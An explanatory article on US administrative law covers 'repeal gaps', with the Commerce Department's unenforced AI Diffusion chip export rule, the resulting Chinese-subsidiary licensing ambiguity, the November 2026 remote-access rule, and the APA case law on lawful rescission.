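# Regulatory gaps when AI rules are rescinded without replacement

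## What does it mean for a rule to be rescinded without a replacement?

In US administrative law, rescission is the formal repeal of a rule by the agency that made it, with or without a replacement. Either way, the official code then shows what the law requires. The law is harder to determine when an agency stops applying a rule first and repeals it later, or never. Officials may announce in a press release that they will not enforce the rule, or remove a page from a website, while the rule's text stays in the code. A *repeal gap* is the period between when a rule stops operating in practice and when a formal repeal or replacement settles what the law is. The main example in AI policy is a rule on advanced chip exports that the Commerce Department stopped enforcing in May 2025 but that was still legally in effect a year later.

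Whether an announcement can end a rule depends on what kind of rule it is, and the US government has several kinds.

### The instruments, from statute to executive order

Agencies get their authority to regulate from statutes, the laws that Congress enacts, and may not go beyond that authority, according to the Office of the Federal Register's *A Guide to the Rulemaking Process* (2013).

Under that authority an agency can issue legislative rules, commonly called regulations, which have the force of law. *Agency Rescissions of Legislative Rules* (Bowers and Sheffner, 2021), a Congressional Research Service survey, cites a federal appeals court for the point that a valid legislative rule binds everyone, including courts, as much as a statute does. The Administrative Procedure Act (APA) governs how agencies make and repeal rules and how courts review them. Under the APA, an agency normally publishes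 a proposal and invites comments, usually for 30 to 60 days. It then publishes a final rule that responds to the significant comments, generally at least 30 days before the rule takes effect.

The chip export rule was an interim final rule, which is a legislative rule that takes effect before the agency has considered public comments. The agency needs a legal ground for this shortcut, most often a finding of "good cause", such as an emergency. The federal appeals court in Washington, DC, has held that an interim final rule is in substance the same as any other final rule, and that "interim" refers only to how long the agency intends it to last. People who treat these rules as drafts because of the name are therefore mistaken. An interim rule may also last a long time. Bowers and Sheffner cite the law professor Anne Joseph O'Connell's observation that most agencies never issue the promised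 permanent version and leave the interim one in force.

Guidance is an agency statement that interprets the law or announces how the agency means to use its discretion. It lacks the force of law, so the APA lets agencies issue it without asking for comments. (Agencies sometimes put binding requirements into a document that they call guidance, and courts have tests for catching this.)

Executive orders are written directives from the president, mostly to agencies. An order has legal effect only if the president has the power to issue it under the Constitution or a statute, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Executive Orders*. A valid order lasts until a president, Congress or a court undoes it, which can happen quickly. President George H. W. Bush ordered federal contractors to tell their employees that the law did not require them to join a union. Bill Clinton reversed that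 order in February 1993, George W. Bush revoked Clinton's in February 2001, and Barack Obama revoked Bush's in January 2009, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Executive Orders and Presidential Transitions*.

These differences matter because an agency generally has to end a rule by the same procedure it used to make it. The APA defines "rule making" to include amending and repealing a rule, and the Supreme Court relied on that definition when it stated the principle in *Perez v. Mortgage Bankers Association* (2015). An agency can therefore drop a policy statement without a comment period, but it needs one to drop a legislative rule unless one of the APA's exceptions applies. A repeal gap opens when an agency tries to drop a legislative rule without the required comment period.

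### The Federal Register and the Code

Two publications show whether a federal rule still exists. Agencies publish proposals, final rules and repeals in the Federal Register, the government's daily journal. The Code of Federal Regulations (CFR) incorporates those changes into a collection of general and permanent rules, arranged by subject in 50 titles.

Each final rule in the Federal Register includes instructions to add, revise or remove specific sections or paragraphs of the Code of Federal Regulations, and editors at the Office of the Federal Register carry them out. The government reissues the official volumes only once a year, so a change appears in the next volume published after it takes effect. Most people instead use the eCFR, an online version that the editors update continuously but that is not an official legal edition. Its publishers advise anyone doing legal research to check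 it against the official Code and the daily Register.

Both publications have legal weight. Under the section of the U.S. Code headed *Filing document as constructive notice*, filing a document with the Office of the Federal Register normally counts as notifying everyone it affects, whether or not they read it. A neighbouring section makes the Code of Federal Regulations, as amended by later Federal Register documents, *prima facie* evidence of a rule's text and that the rule is in effect. A court therefore assumes that what is in the Code of Federal Regulations is the law unless someone shows otherwise.

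If an agency disowns a rule only in a press release, the rule stays in the Code of Federal Regulations, because a press release contains no amending instructions for the editors to follow. Anyone who looks up the rule will still find it among the rules in force.

### Seven ways a rule can stop working

A formal rescission is itself a new rule, and one has to read it to know what law remains. Bowers and Sheffner give two contrasting examples. In 2019 the Environmental Protection Agency and the Army Corps of Engineers repealed their 2015 definition of "waters of the United States", the phrase that determines how far the Clean Water Act reaches. The repeal restored the older regulations, which the two agencies replaced with a new definition in April 2020. In 2017 the Department of Agriculture repealed an interim final rule from December 2016, which would have added a paragraph on how the department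 interpreted a statute about the livestock trade, and put nothing in the paragraph's place.

An agency can also stay or delay a rule. A rule may have two dates, an effective date on which it becomes law and a later compliance date by which people must start obeying it, and agencies can try to push back either. New administrations routinely do this with their predecessors' last-minute rules. The Congressional Research Service (2025) described the options at the January 2025 transition as rescinding the rules that had already taken effect and suspending the dates of those that had not. Courts have generally treated a delay as a kind of amendment, subject to the same procedural requirements.

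Congress can overturn a rule under the Congressional Review Act (CRA), which requires agencies to send new rules to Congress before they take effect. If both houses pass a resolution of disapproval and the president signs it, the rule has no force. The agency also may not issue another "in substantially the same form", which blocks the most obvious replacement. The Harvard Environmental and Energy Law Program counts one use of this power before 2017, 16 in 2017, three in 2021 and 22 in 2025.

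Vacatur is a court order that sets aside a rule or its repeal. It ordinarily returns the law to where it stood before the agency acted, so vacating a repeal brings back the old rule. The reach of such an order is disputed. In 2022 the solicitor general, who argues the government's cases at the Supreme Court, contended that the APA lets a court set a rule aside only for the parties to the lawsuit. The Congressional Research Service's *"Set Aside" and Vacatur Under the Administrative Procedure Act* (2025) contrasts this position with decades of practice in the federal courts. Under the solicitor general's view, a rule could still bind a company after a court had set it aside for a competitor.

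A president can revoke an executive order with a signature, but legislative rules that agencies have already issued because of the order remain in force, and each must be repealed separately.

In a non-enforcement policy, an agency announces that it will not act against breaches of a rule that remains in effect. The Supreme Court held in *Heckler v. Chaney* (1985) that courts usually cannot review an agency's decision not to enforce. But the policy binds only the agency. Other people with legal standing (a sufficient personal stake in the matter) can still sue, as Dowd points out in *Heckler v. Chaney (1985)*, a short summary of the case.

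Finally, an agency can take a document off its website. This changes nothing for a legislative rule, since the text is in the Code. It matters more for guidance, because the web page may be the only copy the public can easily reach. The Administrative Conference of the United States (ACUS), a federal body that advises agencies on procedure, notes that if an agency neither published a document in the Federal Register nor posts it online, people can get it only through a freedom-of-information request. ACUS also notes that guidance can lapse without being rescinded, because a later law or court ruling overtakes it or because staff stop using it. A dead link could mean any of these things, or only that the website was redesigned. Some statutes require agencies to announce the withdrawal of certain guidance, but no law requires notice for other guidance, according to The Regulatory Review's *Making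 Inoperative Guidance Accessible to All* (2022). ACUS has issued nonbinding recommendations that agencies label inoperative documents as "rescinded" or "superseded" and publicize a document's withdrawal at least as widely as its release.

### Four questions

When a rule is rescinded without a replacement, the question "what is the law?" splits into four, and each can have a different answer on the same day.

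1. What text is on the books? The Code, read together with later issues of the Federal Register, settles this for legislative rules. For guidance one has to find the document.
2. What does the agency enforce? Its public statements, its instructions to staff and the cases it brings are the evidence.
3. What would a court apply? This is a prediction. It normally starts from the text, but it also depends on who is suing and on whether the judge thinks the rule, or the attempt to end it, was lawful.
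4. What has the government promised next? It may have promised a formal repeal, a replacement, both or nothing.

A repeal gap exists when a rule has had legal effect and either the answers to the first three questions no longer agree or nobody outside the agency can work out one of them. The fourth answer helps indicate how long the gap may last and what a company should prepare for, but a promise of future rules does not create a gap by itself, because governments often make such promises.

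Plain deregulation is different because it requires less of people and leaves the law clear. After the Department of Agriculture's 2017 repeal, the new paragraph was not in the regulations and the department was not applying it. People could dislike the result, or be unsure how a court would read the underlying statute, but they had no reason to doubt that the rule was gone.

A repeal gap also requires that a rule existed. Agencies often withdraw a finished rule after sending it to the Federal Register but before it is published, particularly when a new president takes office. In one case that Bowers and Sheffner discuss, the Interior Department withdrew a rule two days after the Register's office received it, and the appeals court found nothing unlawful in that. In another, *Chen v. INS* (1996), a court held that an immigration rule that President Clinton had directed the government to withdraw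 before publication had no legal effect. Such a rule never bound anyone, even if a leaked copy was widely read. The chip export rule, by contrast, had been published and had taken effect before Commerce disowned it. Commerce did so two days before the main compliance date, when companies did not yet have to follow most of the rule.

### Three invented cases

Suppose a legislative rule requires every company that rents out large computing clusters to send an agency a quarterly list of its foreign customers. The agency decides that this is too much paperwork. It could end the rule in three ways.

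It might publish a final rule in the Federal Register on 1 March that removes the quarterly list and requires an annual one instead, with both changes taking effect on 1 April. It might publish a final rule on the same dates that removes the quarterly list and adds nothing. Or it might put out a press release on 1 March announcing that the rule is finished, that staff have orders not to enforce it, and that a better rule will follow "in the coming months", and then publish nothing in the Federal Register. By May the four answers look like this:

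| | Same-day replacement | Clean repeal | Press release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text on the books | Annual list | No list | Quarterly list |
| What the agency enforces | Annual list | Nothing | Nothing |
| What a court would apply | Annual list | No list | Probably the quarterly list, if a case reached it |
| What comes next | Nothing promised | Nothing promised | A new rule, no date |

The same-day replacement leaves no gap, since the old duty ends at the moment the new one begins.

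A clean repeal does not create a regulatory gap either, although "rescinded without a replacement" describes it exactly. A company that stops sending lists on 1 April knows it is no longer required to send them. This would be true even if the agency had promised a new rule for the following year, because the company would still know its current duties. But if somebody challenged the repeal and a court vacated it, the quarterly list would ordinarily return, and companies that had dismantled their reporting systems might then be unsure of their duties.

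A repeal gap opens only when an agency announces a rescission by press release, leaving in the Code of Federal Regulations a duty that it has said it will not enforce. A court deciding whether the duty still applied would probably begin with the Code. The chip export rule was in this position when the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the executive branch for Congress, examined it. In *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026), a decision issued that May, GAO described the rule as "legally in effect" although its rights and obligations "no longer function in practice". GAO could still cite the rule's provisions from the eCFR, the Code's online edition, as it stood on 17 April 2026, eleven months after the press release.

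The gap in the invented example would close if the agency formally repealed or replaced the rule, or if a court or Congress disposed of it. The agency could also start enforcing the quarterly list again, so that the rule's text, the agency's practice and a court's likely view would agree again. Another press release might be enough to do that.

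## What happened when the US stopped enforcing its AI chip export rule?

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department agency that runs US export controls, issued the AI Diffusion Rule in the last days of the Biden administration. BIS (2025) published it in the Federal Register on 15 January 2025 as an interim final rule, effective 13 January. BIS already required a licence to send the most powerful AI chips to China and a limited set of other countries. The new rule extended that requirement to the whole world but eased it through country tiers and exceptions. It also imposed the first export controls on the weights of some AI models, which are the numbers a model learns in training. According to the law firm Jenner & Block's *What's Next for the AI Diffusion Rule*, the rule was meant to limit adversaries' access to what advanced AI needs and to keep most AI data centres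 in the United States and allied countries.

The rule took effect immediately, but BIS gave exporters until 15 May 2025, 120 days after publication, to comply with the changes.

### The press release and the long wait

BIS announced that it was rescinding the rule just before the 15 May compliance date. *BIS Rescinds AI Diffusion Rule* (2025), by the law firm Wiley, dates the announcement to 12 May and three accompanying documents on advanced chips to 13 May, while other firms date the press release itself to 13 May. According to an update that the law firm Morrison Foerster added to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits* (2025), BIS told its enforcement officials not to enforce the rule or the licence and compliance requirements due on 15 May. It said it would formalize the rescission in the Federal Register and that a "much simpler" replacement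 would follow at some point.

The public comment period on the interim rule was still open when BIS made this announcement. According to BIS's docket, the period ran until mid-May and drew 67 comments.

The promised notice did not appear for the next year. The repeal was officially planned, since the government's spring 2025 regulatory agenda listed an item called "Rescinding: Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion". A final rule went to the White House for review in February 2026, normally one of the last steps before publication, but it was withdrawn in March. The formal repeal came in November 2026 as part of a different and much larger rulemaking with its own docket.

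Law firms described the rule's status so differently that a client who read only one account could easily be misled. The title of Wiley's May 2025 alert treats the rescission as done. Greenberg Traurig's *Navigating GPU Export Controls and AI Use Restrictions in Data Center Operations* (December 2025) said that the administration "has revoked" the Biden-era restrictions, and that industry was in an interim phase, unsure how to manage current and future limits. But the rule was still in the Code of Federal Regulations. By mid-2026 the descriptions were more careful. Miller & Chevalier's *BIS Export Controls* (2026) noted that BIS had still not formally rescinded the rule, and Pillsbury, commenting on the GAO decision of May 2026, concluded that companies were left to make "risk-based decisions" about compliance.

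This made little practical difference to most exporters, because they had never started complying with the worldwide licence requirement and officials had said they would not enforce it. The problem was an older obligation that the Diffusion Rule had incorporated.

### How the older duty ended up inside the new rule

Under the *headquarters licence requirement*, a seller needs a licence to send advanced chips to any company headquartered in China, or whose ultimate parent is headquartered there, wherever the company itself is located. BIS created the requirement in *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), an interim final rule of that October, and it took effect on 17 November. It also covers Macau and the other countries in Country Group D:5, which are under a US arms embargo, but China is the one that matters here, so "Chinese" below stands for the whole group. Without the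 requirement, a Chinese firm that could not import the chips could have opened a subsidiary in a country where no licence was needed and bought them there.

The ambiguity developed in three steps, and BIS's *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026) lists the section numbers.

1. In November 2023 the headquarters requirement went into section 744.23 of the export regulations, which deals with who the buyer is and what the buyer will do with the goods. It covered all the controlled AI chips. The regulations sort these into a top band, labelled ".a", and a less powerful band, labelled ".b". Nvidia's Blackwell chips are in the top band. A different section, 742.6, dealt with destinations, meaning the countries to which any shipment needed a licence.
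2. In January 2025 the Diffusion Rule made every country a destination that needed a licence for top-band chips. It did this in section 742.6, in a paragraph with the unwieldy number 742.6(a)(6)(iii)(A). Since a licence was now necessary everywhere, a separate duty for Chinese-owned buyers abroad would have added little, and BIS moved it for the top band out of section 744.23 and into the new worldwide requirement. The requirement for the weaker band stayed where it was.
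3. In May 2025 BIS told its officials not to enforce the Diffusion Rule. It did not amend either section. The only text that required a licence to sell a Blackwell chip to a Chinese firm's foreign subsidiary was now a paragraph that the Diffusion Rule had written.

None of these steps looks careless by itself. The move in January 2025 was tidy drafting, assuming the worldwide requirement would take effect. A formal repeal would have needed instructions for section 744.23, and whoever drafted them would probably have noticed that the section no longer covered the top chips.

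### One sale under each reading

Suppose that in October 2025 a distributor without a licence wants to ship Blackwell chips to a company in Malaysia whose parent is based in Shenzhen. Whether it may do so depends on which licence requirements the US stopped enforcing after its May 2025 announcement.

If the announcement covered the whole paragraph in section 742.6, BIS will not ask for a licence and the distributor will ship. Section 744.23 no longer mentions top-band chips, and Malaysia was not on the list of countries that needed a licence before 2025.

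On BIS's reading, the announcement covered only what was new in the Diffusion Rule. The licence requirement for Chinese-owned buyers dates from 2023, so it still applied after it moved to a new section, and officials could enforce it throughout. The distributor therefore breaks the law if it ships without a licence.

The text of the Code supports the same conclusion more directly. The paragraph, which the press release left in place, requires a licence for Malaysia regardless of who owns the buyer, so the distributor needs one, as it would for a purely Malaysian customer.

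A small change to the sale shows what is odd about the first reading. All the answers in the table assume that no licence exception applies.

| Sale in October 2025 | Whole paragraph switched off | BIS's reading | Text of the Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blackwell chips to the Malaysian subsidiary of a Chinese firm | No licence enforced | Licence needed | Licence needed |
| Blackwell chips to a Malaysian-owned firm in Malaysia | No licence enforced | No licence enforced | Licence needed |
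| Weaker ".b" chips to the Malaysian subsidiary of a Chinese firm | Licence needed | Licence needed | Licence needed |

On the first reading, a seller could ship the strongest chips to a Chinese subsidiary without a licence but would need one for the weaker chips. It is hard to believe that Commerce intended this. The Diffusion Rule had also moved the old licence requirement for direct shipments to China into the same paragraph, so if the whole paragraph was not in force, a seller could have sent Blackwell chips straight to Shanghai. None of the reporting suggests that companies did this. They seem to have assumed that the old list of restricted destinations still applied.

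That assumption is the weak point in the case for the loophole. A company that read the press release as a return to the 2024 regulations had to accept both the old list and the old section 744.23, which required the licence. It could conclude that the Malaysian sale needed no licence only by reading section 742.6 as it stood before the Diffusion Rule and section 744.23 as the rule had amended it.

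A distributor's lawyer could answer that a licence requirement has to appear in the text of the regulations. The one that applied to this sale was in a paragraph from the Diffusion Rule, and the government had publicly ordered its officials not to enforce that rule's licence requirements. The lawyer might add that the company should not have to guess which parts of a rule its regulator privately regards as older requirements.

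### The guidance of 31 May 2026

A little over a year after the press release, BIS issued guidance on whether the November 2023 requirement was "still being enforced" for top-band chips, a question it said it had recently received. It confirmed that the requirement was still enforced. Its policy of not enforcing the worldwide requirement covered only buyers that were neither based in China nor owned by a parent based there. Reuters (Freifeld and Potkin) quoted a BIS spokesperson as saying that the guidance clarified requirements "that have been in place since 2023".

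BIS's position is therefore that the headquarters requirement applied throughout and that any apparent gap was a misunderstanding. Considerable evidence supports this. BIS describes the policy as concerning the Diffusion Rule's "new compliance requirements", but the headquarters requirement was already 18 months old when the press release came out. The alternative reading produces the odd results in the table. The guidance also refers companies to the procedure for voluntarily disclosing their own violations, which would be strange if BIS thought the earlier sales had been lawful.

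BIS can be criticised for its May 2025 press release, which left unclear whether earlier licence requirements still applied to Chinese subsidiaries. Morrison Foerster's summary of the release mentions the rule and its licence requirements, but no exception for requirements that existed before the rule. BIS could have added one sentence about Chinese subsidiaries at the time, but did not do so for over a year. Baker McKenzie's *BIS Clarifies that License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* traces the guidance to questions from industry, which is some evidence that specialists could not tell whether the requirements applied.

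BIS's later statements are also hard to reconcile. In its May 2026 guidance, BIS said that the headquarters requirement "continues to apply" under section 742.6(a)(6)(iii)(A), which is the Diffusion Rule's paragraph. In November 2026 it wrote that the Diffusion Rule "has never been enforced". Both statements can be true only if the headquarters requirement does not count as part of the rule whose text contained it. BIS takes that view, which is possible, but an exporter reading the Code in 2025 could not have known it.

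BIS is probably right on the law, because the text of the Code required a licence in any event, but it has the weaker argument on whether companies had fair warning. A company's exposure to penalties, covered in a later section, may depend on both issues.

The guidance let operators of data centres that already had the chips continue using, storing and servicing them "until further notice", provided that they were "bona fide" operators who otherwise followed the regulations. BIS did not define "bona fide". It soon clarified in *Frequently Asked Questions about Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements* (2026), updated on 17 June, that the guidance also covered servers and other products containing the chips. This mattered to anyone in the position of the distributor above, since Blackwell chips are usually sold as parts of servers.

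The law firm Hogan Lovells warned exporters in *BIS's new enforcement guidance clarifies license requirement for exports* that "moving forward" BIS could bring cases over such sales under strict liability, without having to prove that the seller knew it was breaking the rules.

When BIS issued this guidance, the loophole had been open for about one year, from mid-May 2025 to the end of May 2026. Some reports say 18 months, which is roughly the length of the whole repeal gap, from the press release to the formal rescission in November 2026.

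### What companies did in the meantime

The best-known estimate of how many chips sellers exported to Chinese companies' foreign subsidiaries during the year is in the hundreds of thousands. It comes from a Reuters report of 31 May 2026, in which Freifeld and Potkin wrote that the number was unclear and attributed the estimate to one anonymous industry source "with deep supply-chain knowledge". Reuters gave no supporting document, no breakdown by seller, buyer or country, and no explanation of how the source arrived at the figure. The estimate may well be right, but it is too weakly supported to quote as a count.

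Chris McGuire, a former State Department official who works on technology and national security, wrote on social media that Chinese companies had been buying Blackwell chips "very likely at scale" and called the loophole "a HUGE problem", but he gave no figure. An unsigned paper dated Friday 29 May that circulated in Washington claimed that "the floodgates have quietly opened". BIS posted its guidance two days after that date. This sequence, which people familiar with the matter described to Reuters, suggests that the paper prompted the guidance, though BIS mentioned only the questions it had received.

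Press accounts became more definite the further they were from the original Reuters report, which said that the chips "may have been making their way" to the subsidiaries. The Jakarta Post's *US to halt Nvidia AI chip shipments to Chinese firms outside China* (2026), another version of the Reuters story, added that this might have gone on for almost a year, and named Nvidia's newer Rubin chips and an AMD model alongside Blackwell. Asia Times then reported that Chinese firms' overseas units had "purchased freely" high-end Nvidia servers through Singapore and Malaysia. The public evidence supports only the original Reuters wording.

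A Nvidia official, however, told Reuters that the guidance changed nothing for the company, because Commerce had "clearly imposed" a licence requirement on it in a letter and it could not ship the chips. US export law allows BIS to impose a licence requirement on a single company by notifying it directly. If the letter was as Nvidia described it, it would explain why the largest seller did not think it could make the sales without a licence. Reuters did not report the letter's date or terms. AMD, the other big American maker of such chips, did not immediately respond to Reuters.

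Nvidia's statement and the source's estimate can both be true, because a letter to Nvidia binds only Nvidia. A server manufacturer or distributor that had bought chips lawfully, without receiving its own letter, would have had to work out its duties from the public regulations and the press release. If large numbers of chips did reach Chinese subsidiaries, this seems the most likely route, but Freifeld and Potkin did not report how the chips got there.

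Officials in Washington disagreed about whether Chinese companies could legally buy Nvidia's Blackwell servers through subsidiaries abroad. The Next Web's *Trump officials fear a loophole let Chinese firms buy Nvidia Blackwells* reported that some in the administration worried that companies had been able to do so. BIS has said publicly that the licence requirement was in place all along, which implies that any such purchase without a licence was a violation. Whether the sellers broke the law depends on which view is correct.

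### The separate doubt about chip factories

McGuire raised a second problem, which the May guidance did not address. Foundries make chips to other companies' designs, and the largest is TSMC in Taiwan. A Chinese chip designer that cannot buy from Nvidia might use a front company in a third country to order its own AI chips from a foundry.

BIS had tried to deal with this in January 2025 with *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025), a rule separate from the Diffusion Rule. It requires a foundry to presume that certain advanced chips are top-band AI chips meant for data centres. The foundry can overcome the presumption in a few ways, for example if BIS has approved the chip's designer. Otherwise it must treat the chip as controlled.

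The presumption that a chip is top-band only has an effect if such a chip then needs a licence. The foundry rule relies on the licence requirement in section 742.6(a)(6)(iii)(A), the same paragraph that contains the worldwide requirement BIS stopped enforcing. This seems to leave a gap. If a foundry cannot overcome the presumption for an order from a Singapore designer that looks independent, it treats the chip as top-band. But shipping a top-band chip to Singapore no longer needs a licence that BIS will enforce, unless the designer has a Chinese parent. A front company hides its parent, so the foundry has to find out who owns the designer, which the presumption was supposed to make unnecessary.

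McGuire said the effect was to drop the requirement for extra checks. TSMC declined to comment to Reuters. BIS evidently considered the foundry rule still in force, because it amended the rule in April 2026 to postpone one of its dates. Miller & Chevalier also told clients that the rule remained in effect. The checks were therefore still legally required, but it was much less clear what a foundry risked by skipping them. There is no public figure, even from an anonymous source, for chips that got through this way.

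### The rule of November 2026

On 15 November 2026 BIS announced an interim final rule, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026). It appeared in the Federal Register on 19 November (91 FR 74970) and took effect the same day. BIS (2026) said in its press release that the rule had been written "by and at the direction of" the Treasury Department and the National Security Council. Because of an executive order, the rule uses the term "Super Intelligence" where earlier rules used "Artificial Intelligence".

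The rule formally repeals most of the Diffusion Rule, including the worldwide licence requirement, several related exceptions, and the control on AI model weights. BIS has not replaced the control on model weights.

Some of the Diffusion Rule survives. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), BIS kept a licence exception for chips used in manufacturing and the worldwide reach of the provision that applies US controls to advanced chips made abroad with US technology. The firm notes that the validity of such provisions had been in doubt since May 2025. This uncertainty has received less attention than the problem with Chinese subsidiaries, but both arose because BIS disowned the whole rule in a press release without specifying which parts it wanted to keep.

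The headquarters licence requirement also continues. BIS describes it in the new rule as an existing requirement on which the new controls build.

BIS then began requiring a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, which it regards as places where chips are especially likely to be diverted. Buyers with a US headquarters or a US ultimate parent are exempt, subject to reporting. BIS also narrowed the ways in which foundries can overcome the presumption about advanced chips. The new licence requirement further reduces the foundry problem, because an order from a designer in Singapore now leads to a chip that needs a licence.

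The largest addition concerns remote access, because Chinese companies can rent time on chips in somebody else's data centre. The new section 744.24 requires a licence to supply advanced chips when the supplier knows they are going to a data centre that provides "significant" computing power to Chinese-headquartered companies. The threshold is 12 million units of total processing performance, a measure that multiplies a chip's speed, in trillions of operations per second, by the number of bits in each number it handles. An Nvidia Blackwell B200 chip performs about 2,250 trillion 16-bit operations per second, which makes 36,000 units. About 330 of these chips reach the threshold, which is fewer than five of Nvidia's 72-chip racks. Linked data centres count together. The rule exempts commercial recommender systems, such as those that online shops and social media companies use.

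If the distributor repeated the Malaysian sale today, it would need a licence both because the buyer has a Chinese parent and because the buyer is in Malaysia. Each ground applies under both the text and BIS's stated practice.

### Existing data centres and the argument about the past

A data centre that was already providing significant computing power to Chinese-headquartered companies before 19 November 2026 must get a licence within 90 days, by 17 February 2027, to continue. Operators that do not get one "face future export restrictions", a vague phrase that is milder than saying they would be breaking the law. BIS will decide applications under the new control case by case. A separate 30-day clause protects some shipments that were already on their way.

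The milder wording may stem from BIS's earlier opinions on cloud computing. According to Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), BIS concluded in a January 2009 advisory opinion that its regulations did not cover providing computing capacity over a grid or cloud, and it reaffirmed this in 2014. Customers who rent computing time do not receive the chips, so nothing has been exported to them. Wiley concludes that before November 2026 US export controls did not stop data centres from providing remote access to customers in places where shipping the chips would have required a licence.

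In the new rule, BIS included statements about the legal status of past data centre deployments that Chinese-headquartered companies used remotely. Morrison Foerster calls these statements "significant but contestable". If BIS means that such deployments already needed a licence, operators can point to the 2009 and 2014 opinions, which many of them presumably relied on. BIS would have a stronger argument about the chips than about the service. A seller who shipped Blackwell servers to a Malaysian data centre that really belonged to a Chinese company needed a licence under the headquarters requirement, whether or not renting out the servers also required one. That argument does not apply where the operator was independent and merely had Chinese customers, and there the older opinions seem to favour the operator.

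The dispute matters in practice because the same operators must now decide whether to apply for a licence, and an application would presumably describe what they had been doing until then. BIS is accepting comments on the rule until 19 January 2027, about four weeks before the operators' deadline.

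## What must a US agency do to rescind a rule lawfully?

BIS ended most of the AI Diffusion Rule by publishing another rule, which is the standard method under the APA. The APA defines rule making to include repeal, so an agency must normally take public comments first, and it must give reasons that hold up in court. Judges review the procedure and the reasons separately, and a repeal can fail on either.

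### Notice and comment

An agency that proposes to repeal a rule must name its legal authority for the change, and it must state the basis and purpose of the final repeal. The people the rule protects often have the most to lose, and the comment period is their main chance to object before the repeal is final.

The usual 30-day wait before a rule takes effect does not apply to a rule that lifts a restriction, so an agency can make such a repeal effective the day it publishes the final version.

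The APA exempts some subjects entirely from notice and comment, including military and foreign affairs, agency management, and public property, loans, grants, benefits and contracts. Congress has separately exempted most export control rules, so the chip rule is a poor guide to what other agencies may do. The next section explains how far that exemption extends.

### The good cause exception

An agency may also skip the comment period if it finds "for good cause" that notice and comment would be "impracticable, unnecessary, or contrary to the public interest", and briefly explains that finding in the rule. The Congressional Research Service's *The Good Cause Exception to Notice and Comment Rulemaking* (2025) cites a GAO study which found that, from 2003 to 2010, agencies published about 35% of major rules (broadly, those with a yearly economic effect of at least $100 million) and 44% of other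 rules without first proposing them. They cited good cause in most of those cases.

Courts read the exception narrowly. Comments are "unnecessary" if the agency has no choice about what to do, or if the rule is too minor for the public to care about. The other two grounds mostly involve a danger to public health or welfare that would grow during the delay, and the agency has to document that danger. *Evading Notice and Comment in the Second Trump Administration* (Hart-Curran and Kranz, 2026) cites an example from the attorney general's 1947 manual on the APA, in which an air crash investigation uncovers an urgent need for a new safety rule. Courts have also excused agencies where advance notice would cause the harm the rule is meant to prevent. The standard example is a price freeze, because sellers would raise prices during the comment period.

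An ordinary repeal does not fit these exceptions well. A new administration's dislike of a rule is not an emergency, and a rule that somebody wants to repeal is rarely trivial. Asserting that comments would be pointless is also unlikely to succeed. In *City of Billings v. TSA* (2025), the Transportation Security Administration argued that comments would be pointless because it could disclose little about a security rule. The D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, rejected the argument, as the Yale Journal on Regulation reported.

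### The duty to give reasons

An agency that has taken comments must still show that its decision was not "arbitrary" or "capricious", the APA's general test for agency decisions. Four Supreme Court cases set out how this test applies when an agency changes its position.

In *Motor Vehicle Manufacturers Association v. State Farm* (1983), the Supreme Court held that a repeal must meet the same test as a new rule. It rejected the carmakers' argument that courts should treat a repeal like a decision not to regulate in the first place, which they barely review. The case concerned a 1977 standard that required carmakers to fit either airbags or automatic seat belts. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration rescinded it in 1981. Carmakers planned to use automatic belts in about 99% of cars, and passengers could easily detach most of these permanently, so the agency doubted that the standard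 would save enough lives to justify its cost of about $1 billion. All nine justices faulted the agency for never considering the obvious alternative of requiring airbags. Five also thought it had dismissed automatic belts too quickly, since a belt that stays fastened until somebody detaches it may get more use than one that people must buckle every time. The case went back to the agency, and in 1984 the Transportation Department ordered automatic protection unless enough states made wearing seat belts compulsory.

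Some lower courts took *State Farm* to mean that an agency needs better reasons for changing a policy than for adopting one. The Court rejected that reading by five votes to four in *FCC v. Fox* (2009). The Federal Communications Commission had long tolerated a single swear word on air, but it dropped this approach in 2004 and later found that Fox had broken the indecency rules with two live awards shows. The Court held that an agency need not prove the new policy better than the old one, but must show that it knows it is changing position, that the statute allows the new policy, and that there are good reasons for it. The agency must give a fuller explanation if the new policy contradicts its earlier findings of fact, or if people have come to rely heavily on the old one.

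The deciding factor in *Encino Motorcars v. Navarro* (2016) was reliance on an existing policy. Since 1978 the Labor Department had accepted that car dealers did not owe overtime pay to service advisers, who sell repairs to customers. In 2011 it reversed this position with almost no explanation, although dealers had based their pay arrangements on it. The Supreme Court held that the new regulation deserved no deference and told the lower court to interpret the statute without it.

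The Department of Homeland Security ended DACA, a programme that protected from deportation about 700,000 people who had come to the US as children and let them work, because the attorney general had concluded that it was unlawful. But his objection concerned the work permits and other benefits. In *DHS v. Regents of the University of California* (2020), the Supreme Court ruled, five to four, that the department should have considered keeping the protection from deportation without the benefits, and should have weighed how far people had relied on the programme. The Court did not consider the fuller reasons the department offered nine months after its decision, because an agency must defend a decision on the reasons it gave at the time or make a new decision.

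### A checklist, and an invented repeal

Suppose an agency made a rule two years ago that requires vendors of AI tools for screening job applicants to commission an outside audit every year. It relied on a pilot study in which auditors found serious errors in a quarter of the tools. Under new leadership, the agency proposes to repeal the rule, takes comments for 60 days, and then publishes the repeal with a two-sentence explanation that audits slow innovation and that customers will drop bad tools on their own. The cases suggest six questions for a court.

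1. Does the statute allow the repeal? Yes, if Congress merely permitted the agency to require audits. If Congress ordered it to, the agency cannot drop the requirement.
2. Did the agency follow the procedure? Yes.
3. Does the agency acknowledge that it is changing its position? Yes, since a repeal with that title can hardly hide it.
4. Does it deal with its own earlier evidence? No. The claim that customers will spot bad tools sits badly with a pilot in which auditors found errors that customers had missed, and under *Fox* the agency has to explain why it now sees things differently.
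5. Did it consider narrower changes? No. Several commenters suggested auditing only large vendors, or auditing every third year. After *State Farm*, ignoring them is probably the quickest way to lose.
6. Did it weigh reliance? No. Vendors have signed three-year contracts with auditors, and employers have stopped running their own checks.

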